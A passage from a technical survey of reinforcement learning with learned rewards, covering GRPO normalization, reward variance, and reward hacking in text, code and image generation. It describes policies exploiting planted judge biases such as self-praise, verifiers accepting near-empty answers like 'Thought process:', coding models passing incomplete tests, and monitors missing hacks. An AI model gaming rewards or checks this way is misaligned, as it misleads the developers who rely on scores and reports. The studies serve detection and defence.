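| None (original model) | 61.30 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge, 10% of outcomes flipped | 67.92 | 22.90 |

Turning the same scores into win rates added only 0.7 points, while switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. Wang, Li and colleagues still consider the change to relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, because it greatly reduced the dark style even with the old scorer. Their evidence is mainly sample images, since UniGenBench measures agreement with the prompt rather than appearance. PickScore rose in the HPSv2 run even though the images visibly deteriorated, so a second learned scorer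 can miss the same fault.

Pref-GRPO also argues that win rates work better because they spread the rewards out. But the method still divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread alone can't make the advantages more informative. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the best always gets an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. Win rates do limit outliers, because a single unusual score could otherwise get an advantage of up to 2.65. Comparing two images side by side may also reveal differences that separate scoring would miss.

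The run with flipped outcomes suggests that the method tolerates random errors. But the flips were independent, so the test doesn't show how the method handles a judge that consistently prefers dark images.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Without the division, saturation slows training instead of making it noisier. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and defines *reward variance* as the variance of the scores among a policy's own outputs for a prompt. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a reward variance near zero, because ranking accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores.

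Their main theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the mean reward by a given amount. That time is at least proportional to

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\big]\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $r$ is the reward model used for training. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Reducing the standard deviation of the scores by a factor of 20 reduces the variance by a factor of 400 and multiplies the minimum time by about 7.4. The actual slowdown can be much worse. In the idealized training of the earlier sections, where each update multiplies an output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance, so the same change would make progress 400 times slower at first.

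The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It covers policies that produce text one token at a time, and its objective is the mean reward minus a KL penalty, with no division by the standard deviation. The constant in the bound depends on the size of the penalty, the length of the outputs and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. The theorem refers to the initial policy, but without a KL penalty any point in a run can count as the start, so it also applies to a policy whose outputs become similar later in the run.

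Two further results assume a *tabular* policy, which can adjust the probability of each output separately. The first is that, for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, and some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate one does this by giving a single good output a much higher score than everything else. The second is that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate the outputs of one policy but not those of another.

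Razin and colleagues tested these claims on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a large reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy rewards on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from other models. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that ranked outputs the same way but gave them closer scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained a policy on each for six passes over the prompts.

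The compressed reward had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. The proxy trained entirely on the policy's own outputs had 66% accuracy on such outputs and a variance of 0.63. Across the six reward models (the five proxies and the compressed true reward), the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built specifically to combine high accuracy with low variance.

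For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the proxies' gains leveled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking. High variance therefore helps mostly by speeding up training, and accuracy matters more in longer runs.

These experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other outputs in the group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages are the same as GRPO's without the division, apart from a constant factor. With the division, compressing an exact reward by a constant factor would change nothing, because GRPO would stretch the differences back to their usual size. This does not help when the scorer is inexact, because the stretching also enlarges its noise.

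### Removing the division

The most direct remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division because it gives questions unequal weight, and the variant without it is known as Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the weights for pass-or-fail rewards. If the policy passes with probability $p$, then in large groups GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, so a small improvement has weight

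$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

GRPO gives a prompt a weight of 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 10 at 99%. It therefore gives the most weight per unit of improvement to prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails. Dr. GRPO gives every prompt the same weight. Both objectives are highest when the policy always passes.

In practice, the weights may matter less than how often a prompt contributes to an update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured both with groups of eight. The average scaling factor was only 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones. But the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 5.3 for easy prompts, because the rewards within a group were more often identical for the hardest prompts.

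Removing the division doesn't make the scores for a prompt more informative, because the division scales signal and noise equally. It only gives saturated groups less influence than the others in the batch. In the earlier example, advantages at a spread of 0.05 would be nine times smaller than at 1.0. If every group is saturated, the batch has no better groups to shift influence to. If the gradient shrinks gradually and uniformly, common optimizers such as Adam also cancel much of the shrinkage, because they divide the gradient by its recent average size.

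Experiments on removing the division have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing it raised the paper's measure of faithful uncertainty expression by 0.06 on average for an 8-billion-parameter model. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, the output format was correct 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it. The correctness reward still improved without the division, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed the failure. With *GDPO*'s proposed method, which normalizes each reward separately, the format was correct 81% of the time.

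### Replacing used-up prompts

Developers can also drop prompts whose outputs no longer get different scores. The DAPO algorithm samples a group of outputs for each prompt and discards the group if every output gets the same reward. *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to the whole training pool. It counts the prompts that still produce different rewards, and replaces the pool when that count declines and the training log meets its other conditions.

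The experiment used a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters and tasks whose answers a program computes. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.8 to 61.1 with 800 new tasks. Replacing the pool at every opportunity used 3,200 new tasks and reached 60.6. After six of the eight training periods, the model scored 60.4, compared with 58.4 for continued training on the old pool. New tasks clearly helped, while careful timing mainly reduced the number needed. Choosing the new tasks by difficulty worked no better than choosing them at random.

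This kind of filter is less reliable when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers, and the policy has completely mastered 90% of the prompts and produces good answers half the time on the rest. The filter discards most groups from the mastered prompts but keeps those in which the judge made a mistake. As a result, 57% of the groups it keeps would contain no real difference in quality. New prompts don't help either if the judge's scale is the limit, because good answers to them will also get the maximum score.

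Yang and colleagues instead tried to get more out of saturated prompts. They selected math problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts and trained two sizes of Qwen3 only on those problems. They averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions in each group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
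| Added score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Two imaginary zero scores in each group | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three imaginary zero scores in each group | 30.7 | 35.9 |

The researchers instructed the policy itself to solve the problem incorrectly, and these wrong solutions gave each group a real contrast between a correct method and an incorrect one. The imaginary zeros lowered the group's average without adding any output, so all eight correct answers got the same positive advantage. However large the resulting update, it contains no information about which answers are better. It only makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it sampled, and it hurt the larger model.

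The same trick may be less useful with a learned judge of essays or images. Adding deliberately bad essays would restore a difference in scores, but the policy would learn to avoid bad writing, which it may already do, rather than to make good essays excellent.

### Comparing with current samples or with fixed anchors

Comparing answers gets around a judge's limited scoring scale, because one of two excellent answers can still be judged better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to choose what each answer is compared with. *Self-competitive ranking* counts an answer's wins against the other answers in its group. *Anchor-guided ranking* counts its wins against a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that a frozen reference policy generated before training.

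They argue for fixed anchors with a derivation. Let $w(y,a)$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to anchor $a$. If both come from the current policy, the gradient of the average win rate $J$ has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[w(y,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x)\big].$$

The first term makes winning answers more likely. The second term appears because each update also changes the anchors. As the anchors improve, an answer of unchanged quality wins less often. If the anchors come from a frozen policy, the second term is zero and the reward for a given answer never changes.

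The derivation doesn't show that moving anchors do much harm. A policy's average win rate against its own samples is always one half, so the gradient of that rate is zero and its two terms cancel. Training works because the algorithm uses only the first term, which points toward a higher win rate against the current policy. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so the update doesn't change if stronger anchors lower every answer's reward equally.

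The main danger is circular preferences. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy can move from B to A, then to C and back to B, beating its previous version each time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues resolve such conflicts within each group by finding a consistent ranking that overrides as few of the judge's preferences as possible, but this doesn't prevent a cycle that develops over many updates.

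Fixed anchors avoid this kind of cycle but can saturate. Suppose eight anchors are equally good, the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and two answers differ by one point. The table shows what happens as the average quality of the two answers rises above that of the anchors.

| Lead over the anchors | Expected wins, better answer | Expected wins, worse answer | Chance that both win all eight |
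|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 | 3.0 | about 0% |
| 2 points | 7.4 | 6.5 | 11% |
| 5 points | 7.97 | 7.91 | 89% |

With a five-point lead, comparisons with the anchors rarely distinguish the two answers, although the better one would still win 73% of direct comparisons.

In the experiments, the policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and each prompt had eight sampled answers and eight anchors. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard v2 are benchmarks that measure the win rate against another model's answers. These are the results with the larger of two judges and a policy that reasons before answering:

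| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard v2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8.2 hours |
| Judge's probability as the reward | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against current samples | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |

Taking a majority vote over eight judgments of each pair raised the AlpacaEval results to 40.0% for current samples and 41.3% for fixed anchors. The extra computing doesn't explain their advantage over the probability method. With the smaller judge and an equal number of queries, that method reached at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for current samples and 35.8% for fixed anchors.

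The smaller judge thus reversed the order of the two ranking methods on this benchmark, so the experiments don't establish that either is better. They also don't test whether fixed anchors saturate late in a long run. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that did best on validation prompts, which would hide a late decline. Fixed anchors can also require more comparisons. A group of eight needs 28 among its own members but 64 with eight anchors, although the run with anchors took less time.

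A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping the anchors fixed until most answers beat nearly all of them, then drawing new anchors from a recent checkpoint. The way answers are scored would stay the same between replacements, and each new set of anchors would make the reward separate answers again. The mean reward would drop at every replacement, so it would not show progress over the whole run. With a rubric, the developer would instead write harder criteria once the answers meet the old ones.

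## Sudden exploits in text and image generation

The straight-line scorer lost accuracy gradually because training moved all the outputs a little further from the ones it was fitted to. Long runs can also fail suddenly. The scores look right for hundreds of updates, then within a few dozen more the policy puts one overrated pattern, such as a stock phrase or a garish color scheme, into most of its outputs. The scorer may have overrated that pattern from the start, but this did little harm while the policy rarely produced it.

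### How a rare pattern takes over

Suppose a share $p_0$ of the starting policy's outputs contain the pattern. Those outputs all score $\delta$ points higher than the rest, which all score the same. In the idealized training of the earlier sections, where each update multiplies an output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, the odds of the pattern grow by a constant factor. This gives the pattern's share $p_t$ after $t$ updates and the time it takes to reach half of all outputs:

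$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\eta\delta t}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\eta\delta}\,\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

If the pattern starts in one output in a million and $\eta\delta$ is 0.05, it reaches 1% of outputs at update 184, half at update 276 and 90% at update 320. A pattern that starts ten times rarer takes another 46 updates to reach half. Doubling $\delta$ halves the wait. Here $\delta$ is the net difference in score, so if the pattern also makes outputs worse in ways that lower the score, $\delta$ shrinks and the wait gets longer.

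Real training can only reinforce what the policy samples. With 512 outputs per update, a one-in-a-million pattern first appears after about 1,950 updates on average, but there is a 5% chance that it appears in the first 100. Two runs with identical settings can therefore fail at very different times. (The policy may also get there in steps, if updates that favor similar outputs make the pattern more likely before it first appears.)

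The usual measurements barely change while the pattern is rare. In the example, the pattern appears in 0.1% of outputs 138 updates before it appears in half of them. An audit of 400 pairs at that point has a 45% chance of including no output with the pattern. Even at 1%, the pattern adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, and if $\delta$ is half a point, it raises the mean reward by 0.005. Reading the highest-scoring outputs is a better way to find the pattern while it is rare. If the pattern always puts an output in the top 1% by score, a tenth of the outputs in that group have it when only 0.1% of all outputs do.

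### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Ordinary judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a known bias. One judge, the language model Qwen3.5-27B, graded each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers call this grade the clean reward. A second judge, using the same model, added 0.5 if it detected one particular feature in the answer. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the total.

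The four planted biases favored particular words (lexical bias), friendly closing phrases (tone), statements praising the answer itself (self-praise) and a rigid three-part structure (format). The researchers planted each bias in two tasks, one that required following detailed instructions and one that required answering medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, all except tone in the instruction task and format in the medical task. The researchers suspect those features were too rare there for the policy to discover in time.

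They dated the onset of hacking to when, at the same step, the average gap between total and clean reward reached one threshold and the share of near-perfect scores that went to answers with the planted feature reached another. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. The reported onset is the step that came up most often, and the range covers all 12 results.

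The gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means one answer in five earns it. Neither condition depends on whether the clean reward has stopped rising, so the onset is the point where the shortcut becomes common, and quality may start to fall earlier or later.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
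| Medical questions | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers. Shortcuts with low ratios generally took longer to spread, which fits the formula. If answers with the feature tend to have a lower clean reward, this cancels part of the bonus and makes $\delta$ smaller. However, the waiting time also depends on how common the feature was at the start, and six runs are too few to separate the two effects.

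In five of the six runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The lexical run on medical questions followed the formula closely. The shortcut's share reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111, so the odds grew by about 10% per step in both intervals. When Wang and colleagues doubled the bonus to 1.0, the share reached 20% sooner, at step 80, but the odds then grew no faster.

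They conclude that how fast a pattern spreads depends mainly on how hard it is for the policy to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time, and the format was the only shortcut that spread slowly. But GRPO may explain part of the result. Once the bonus accounts for most of the difference in scores within a group, doubling it hardly changes the advantages, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The format's share also reached 20% at steps 169 to 171 whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, so something other than the bonus may have caused part of that rise.

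The shortcuts made the policies worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a separate test of this skill, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. The lexical and format policies scored 27.3, and the self-praise policy scored 23.7. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias in the medical task, although it took the longest to appear in both tasks. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers, the self-praise policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same shortcuts.

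### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads a run's prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores but has no access to the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses the likely shortcut, counts how often it occurs at different steps, and narrows down the step where the count starts to rise. With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Most of that error came from the format run, where the onset was gradual and the estimate of step 383 was still inside the range. One analysis cost about five cents.

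General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores didn't help. It judged each step separately, so it couldn't see a pattern spread over time, and a friendly closing phrase looks harmless unless one knows that nearly every answer now ends with it.

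The detector doesn't always identify the shortcut correctly. For example, it dated the onset of the tone bias to within seven steps but described the bias as padding with commentary. It could also read the whole log, including the steps after the shortcut had taken over. Warning a developer during a run would be harder, because the detector would have to recognize the pattern while it was still uncommon.

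Its false-alarm rate is unknown because the researchers tested it only on the six runs where hacking occurred. Testing it on the two runs where the policy ignored the bias would have given some initial evidence. Even a low rate matters if a developer checks often. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent checks, 63% of healthy runs would have at least one.

### Verifiers that accept near-empty answers

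Some exploits require almost no searching. The 2025 paper *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that language models used to verify answers often accept a response containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought process:". A policy may already begin many of its answers with an opening like this, so it only has to learn to stop there. In the formula, $p_0$ and $\delta$ are then both large, so the wait is short.

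This weakness helps explain why *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that learned verifiers could be more accurate than rules on a fixed test set but easier to exploit in training. A test set of serious attempts contains no bare openings, so a verifier can score well on it and still accept them. Developers can check for this fault before training by giving the verifier empty and generic responses to a few thousand questions and counting how many it accepts. During training, a sudden drop in answer length while the reward rises is another sign of it.

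### Distorted images with high scores

Image scorers have similar weaknesses. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards. These included HPS, a preference scorer; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

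Each reward produced its own style. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colors, as HPSv2 did in *Pref-GRPO*, while the object detector and ORM led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. The HPS run also failed abruptly, as its measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Under every reward, many images had structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head.

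Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why training didn't remove these faults. Each pair had one intact image and one that people had marked as flawed, both for the same prompt.

| Scorer | Intact image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
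| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward (the proposed remedy) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the object detector usually gave both images the same score. These scorers mostly neither penalize nor reward distortions. A fault that doesn't affect the score has a $\delta$ of zero, so by itself it would neither spread nor disappear, but it can spread alongside a change that raises the score. For example, if making an object larger and more central helps the detector find it but also tends to distort it, the policy will learn both.

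The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, adds a scorer designed to detect only such faults. It prompts an existing vision-language model to answer whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no". The researchers used about 200 labeled images to optimize the wording of the question automatically, without retraining the model. They evaluated the trained generators, versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, by having GPT-4o rate the realism of their images on a separate benchmark.

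| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case but lowered the aesthetic rating in most of the HPS-based runs, probably because the colors became less vivid. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier progress than either reward alone, but the images remained oversaturated. A combination only helps when one scorer penalizes what the other overrates, and an object detector isn't designed to penalize strong colors.

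The same ratings only partly support the claim that the original rewards ruined the images. Training with any of the rewards raised realism in the smaller model, and training with HPS or the object detector lowered it only in the larger one. The smaller model may have started out so poor that training improved its images overall despite the faults. GPT-4o may also overlook some of the distortions that people notice. ArtifactReward is itself a learned scorer that wrongly ranked 39 of the 202 pairs, so a model trained on it for long enough could exploit it too.

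Scorers for video can also get motion wrong. Suppose a scorer rates each frame separately and averages the results. A still picture held for five seconds then gets the same score as a moving scene whose frames are equally attractive. Motion is hard to generate without blur or distortion, so a policy trained on this score could raise it by making everything move less. A separate reward for motion, which Seedance 1.0 uses, removes this shortcut. But if that reward only measures how much the pixels change, camera shake will raise it, so it also has to measure whether the movement is plausible.

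### Following the gradient through a scorer

The methods described so far use only the score the scorer assigns to each output, so the policy has to sample an exploit before training can reinforce it. Image generators permit a more direct method because both the generator and the scorer are differentiable networks. A developer can calculate how the score would change with every pixel and pass that information back to the generator's parameters.

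A calculation shows why this can make exploits easier to find. A 512 by 512 image with three color channels has $n = 786{,}432$ values. Suppose the score's slope has the same size $g$ for every value, with a random sign. Changing each value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in a random direction changes the score by about $\epsilon g\sqrt n$, because most of the effects cancel out. Changing each value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score increases it by $\epsilon g n$, which is $\sqrt n$, or about 887, times as much. The image looks almost the same in both cases. *Adversarial attacks* work this way to make image classifiers mislabel a picture through changes that people can't see.

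A generator can't set every pixel independently, so it won't reach the full factor of 887. Still, each update moves the generator in the direction that raises the score fastest, even if no image it has produced contains the exploit. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier hypothesis that direct-gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking for this reason. Their runs, which used ordinary reinforcement learning, show that avoiding the scorer's gradient doesn't prevent hacking.

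Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, try to keep the direct gradient but make it harder to exploit. They replace an image's score with the lowest score among all images within a small distance $\rho$ of it:

$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right).$$

The right-hand side approximates that minimum by taking one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The score drops if it was high only because of a narrow peak, but changes little if it is high over a whole neighborhood. The method does the same with the generator's parameters and uses both versions together, without retraining the scorer. It is closely related to the gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues, but it looks for narrow peaks among images as well as among policies.

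Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward, using the existing direct-gradient method AlignProp. HPS rose from 23.57 to 24.93, but PickScore, which they didn't use in training, fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the modified reward, HPS reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. The modification also helped with three other direct-gradient methods and with larger generators, though the gains were mostly smaller.

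The seven-point rise in HPS is surprising, because a method that only prevented exploitation would probably lower the score that training maximizes, or at least not raise it this much. The modified reward seems to have made training more effective in general, so the higher PickScore isn't purely a sign of less hacking. The evidence that narrow peaks cause hacking is indirect. In one run, the sharpness of the reward had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore, but both changed as training went on, so a shared trend could explain the correlation. The evaluation relies mainly on other learned scorers, with support from a 17-person study that the researchers call too small to be conclusive.

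Like the gradient penalty, smoothing can't correct errors that affect a wide range of images, such as a preference for stronger colors. It would remove invisible pixel patterns but leave the oversaturation.

### Predicting the onset before a run

Two runs with the same settings can fail at different times, so a useful forecast has to give a range of possible onsets. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the first step at which at least half of the policy's outputs are hacks. Its rewards are programming tests with planted loopholes, not learned scorers, but a rare exploit spreads in a similar way under both.

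Their simulator doesn't run a language model. For each training prompt, it keeps track of the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step it draws answers at random from these probabilities, computes their GRPO advantages and updates the log odds. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in log odds since the start, the update is roughly

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t),$$

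where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the answers drawn. With $A_t$ at zero and everything else constant, this is the simple growth formula from the start of the section. The important addition is that a hack on one prompt can make hacks more likely on other prompts. The simulator learns the size of these effects from complete training runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the onset in eight different training set-ups for a model with 4 billion parameters, and ran each set-up ten times. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using the median of five real runs to predict the median of the other five was off by 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. For early onsets (the 20th percentile), the simulator was barely more accurate than the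 five real runs.

The policy's hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more at the start took longer to reach a hacking rate of one half. The simple formula leaves out competition from correct answers, which also gain probability when they earn high rewards. This competition may explain why the onset came earlier when easy problems were put first, since only hard problems remained late in the run and correct answers were scarce. Sampling more answers per prompt also made the onset earlier, probably because the policy found the loophole sooner.

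The researchers used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the policy legitimately solved slightly more problems before that point. This is practical because reordering the prompts takes almost no extra work.

However, the simulator can't predict an exploit that never appeared in earlier runs. It requires several complete runs on the same pool of prompts, a way to label every output as a hack or not, and many samples from the starting policy. A developer who could label every exploit of a reward model would already know a lot about the reward model's faults, and might prefer to correct them.

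The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the simulator predicts a takeover that never happens. One of the eight set-ups, which used a lower learning rate, may offer a hint. The error between the simulator and the real runs was exactly zero there, probably because hacking never reached half in either, and the researchers record the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that set-up, the average error rises to 12.9%.

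### Asking the policy about its reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for a warning sign in the policy's own replies. They trained coding models on a reward from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and used a complete set to measure the true reward. At intervals, they showed the policy a fixed collection of faulty programs that pass the incomplete tests. For each program, they asked the policy whether it solves the task, whether it would pass the incomplete tests, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning sign is the share of programs for which all three replies get at least a 4.

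In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, this share passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began around step 164. Hacking counted as sustained when at least 25% of outputs were hacks in two consecutive checks. The share also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among checkpoints where under 5% of outputs were hacks, those with a low share had a hacking rate of 5% after another 20 steps, while those with a high share had a rate of 37%.

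The reasoning the policy wrote while solving problems was a weaker sign. It left out about a third of the understanding of loopholes that direct questions revealed, so a monitor that reads only this reasoning would miss part of the signal.

The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing how the signal developed, so it is descriptive, and they report no false-alarm rate for it. One of their experiments shows how a false alarm could happen. Around step 180, they switched a hacking policy to the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the signal stayed near 0.73. The signal was wrong about the policy's current behavior but accurately reflected its ability to hack, because hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps once the researchers restored the incomplete tests, compared with 164 steps the first time.

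Beigi and colleagues therefore measure something closer to knowledge of the loopholes than intention to use them. A policy that gets better at reviewing code might score higher on the questions without starting to hack. The method requires examples of known exploits and a trusted standard for identifying them, which developers of a preference reward model may not have. The policy must also be able to answer questions about its own task, which most image and video generators cannot do.

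## Correcting a reward model without new labels

The obvious way to repair a reward model that has lost accuracy is to have people compare some of the policy's current outputs. That takes time and money, so researchers have looked for methods that use only existing comparisons. A developer can refit the reward model with different weights on the old comparisons, combine several reward models, compress extreme scores, or split the reward into dimensions and monitor the balance between them. These methods address different problems, and none adds information about kinds of output that nobody has compared.

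### Reweighting the old comparisons

A reward model that can't fit all outputs at once should fit the ones the policy produces now. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, Ackermann and colleagues approach this by *importance weighting*. They keep the original pairs from the starting policy $\pi^1$ but multiply each pair's loss by how much more likely the pair is under the current policy $\pi^i$:

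$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^1}\big[\,w\,\ell(\theta)\,\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the usual loss for one pair. If both answers are three times as likely as before, the pair's loss is multiplied by nine. The formula assumes that people would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy produced it, so the labelers' choice cancels out of the weight. The method therefore corrects a drop in the reward model's agreement with people on current outputs, but not a change in how people judge.

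In theory the reward model needs refitting after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so the algorithm works in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to labeled pairs from the starting policy.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled answers.
3. Compute the weight of every original pair under the current policy, and refit the reward model.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value function and the optimizer.
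5. Repeat from step 2.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs and later to measure how often the policy's answer beat a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
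| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

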